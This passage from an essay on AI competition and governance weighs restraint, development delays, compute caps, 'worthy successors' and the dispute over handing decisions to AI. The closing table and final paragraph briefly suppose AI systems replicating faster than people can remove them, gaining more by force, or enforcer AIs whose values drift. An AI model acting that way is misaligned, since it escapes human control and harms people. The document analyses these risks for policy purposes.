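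Whether to restrain competition depends on how bad each outcome would be and how likely the restraint is to be good rather than oppressive. Suppose good restraint produces a future worth 90 out of 100, and oppressive restraint one worth 10. If unrestrained competition would be worth 40, restraint is better on average when it has more than a 37.5 per cent chance of being good. If competition would be worth 70, that chance must exceed 75 per cent. Nobody can estimate these values with much confidence, and Carlsmith thinks a competitive world might resemble nature today, with much to admire but also much suffering.

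Someone in Carlsmith's audience suggested allowing every set of values except the few that make agreement impossible. Carlsmith replied that people would first have to examine all the other ways good values might be at a disadvantage, but he agreed that the problem would be easier if only a narrow range of values needed restraining. A narrow ban would also give its enforcers less power to abuse.

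### Buying time

Slower AI development wouldn't refute any premise of the argument, but it would give people more time to study how AI systems interact and to build institutions that include humans. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, supports slowing down but rejects a full pause. He thinks a pause is infeasible and that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

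Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quoted the announcement on the forum LessWrong, where one commenter wondered whether the company would have moved its computers to other work at that point anyway.

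The delay probably does little to slow AI overall. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, used a model to estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

Waiting periods look more promising. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to develop future ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. This would slow AI systems' work on designing their successors. In the model that Lifland used, the longer wait delays the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting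 period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Limiting the computing power used to make AI more capable might give people more time. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies shift some of this computing power to serving customers and safety research, and that independent auditors verify how the companies use their computers. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (AI rapidly improving AI) by a year. They don't expect a year to be enough, and would use it to set up a more lasting policy.

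Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years. Since the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Häggström (2026) is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, comparing the industry to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Amodei is offering to slow from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when the driver needs to stop.

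These critics make a good case that a short delay achieves little by itself. A company that slows down alone may also lose customers to less careful rivals, as Hendrycks warns. Amodei answers that competition can also reward safety. He asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This could encourage precautions that take little time or money, but it is less likely to persuade a rival to accept years of delay.

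### Successors worth having

If competition will keep changing AI values whatever people do, people could try to create AI whose success they would be glad about for its own sake, instead of trying to keep AI loyal to present human wishes. This approach accepts the conclusion that seed values will only partly govern the future, and it changes what counts as a good outcome. Parents do something similar when they pass on what they know and care about to children who will face problems the parents can't foresee.

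The most obvious way to give AI human values is to build detailed simulations of human brains, which would start with those values. But human-level AI will probably arrive before anyone can build such simulations. Researchers might instead work out how the brain produces values and build AI that produces them in the same way. Such a mind could lack many human quirks and still have a life worth caring about. One writer who finds endless competition plausible guessed that a future run by an unknown, alien-like AI species would be worth about 10 per cent as much as one in which humans stayed in control. The writer hoped that deliberate design could raise that figure.

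To do this well, people would need to know which features make a mind's life valuable. Carlsmith leaves open whether every intelligent agent that can reflect on itself will be conscious, or whether competition could produce highly capable minds with no experience. If consciousness is easily lost, people could create worthy successors that lose what made them worthy within a few redesigns. A happy AI civilisation could also treat humans badly, so this approach doesn't replace efforts to protect people.

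### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

Most of these measures assume that people want to stay in charge. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view argue that once AI is better than people at preventing disasters or curing disease, refusing to let it decide could be unethical. They compare handing over authority to letting self-driving cars take over once they are safer than human drivers.

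The report quoted Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, as writing that people shouldn't accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither had named Anthropic. Dean Ball of OpenAI said it was extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, although they don't all think it would be good. Mills also cited Amodei's earlier remarks that society should turn some life-critical decisions over to AI, and his view that humans should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions.

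Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, but Axios stood by its original report. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he distinguishes AI governing society, which he opposes, from AI completing a task such as designing a cancer drug. He wants AI to remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he also accuses rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products.

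The public positions are closer than the argument suggests, since Amodei and Altman both say that people should stay in control. The distinction between governing and completing tasks is harder to maintain over time. An AI that chooses which loans to approve is completing a task, but AI systems that made nearly all such choices would largely decide which businesses grew. Designing the next AI model is also a task, and people who delegated all of it would no longer choose which systems reproduced. Amodei recognises this danger and wants meaningful human supervision of that work.

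### Which measures still help if seed values fade?

Some proposals need early values to last, while others rely on self-interest or on outside control.

| Measure | If seed values fade | Main threat to it |
|---|---|---|
| Replication limits | Still useful | Copies that spread faster than people can remove them |
| A mostly aligned population | Useful only if it has already established stable habits of cooperation | Outliers with a lasting advantage |
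| Legal rights and market rules | Still useful while peace pays | AI systems that can gain more by force |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Still useful | The speed of human thought |
| Restraint of competition | Useful if its enforcers keep their values | Oppression, stagnation or drift among the enforcers |
| Delay | Useful if people spend the time well | Rivals who don't slow down |
| Worthy successors | Useful if the traits that make them worthy last | Selection against those traits |

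Targeted support would also still help, because it rewards AI systems for what they do, whatever they value. But people might need AI to judge which systems had earned support, just as they might need it to find unauthorised copies or audit a company's computers. If the values of the AI systems doing this work faded, the measures would fail too. People could reduce this risk by leaving some enforcement to simple devices that don't learn, such as chips that only run programs with a valid signature.
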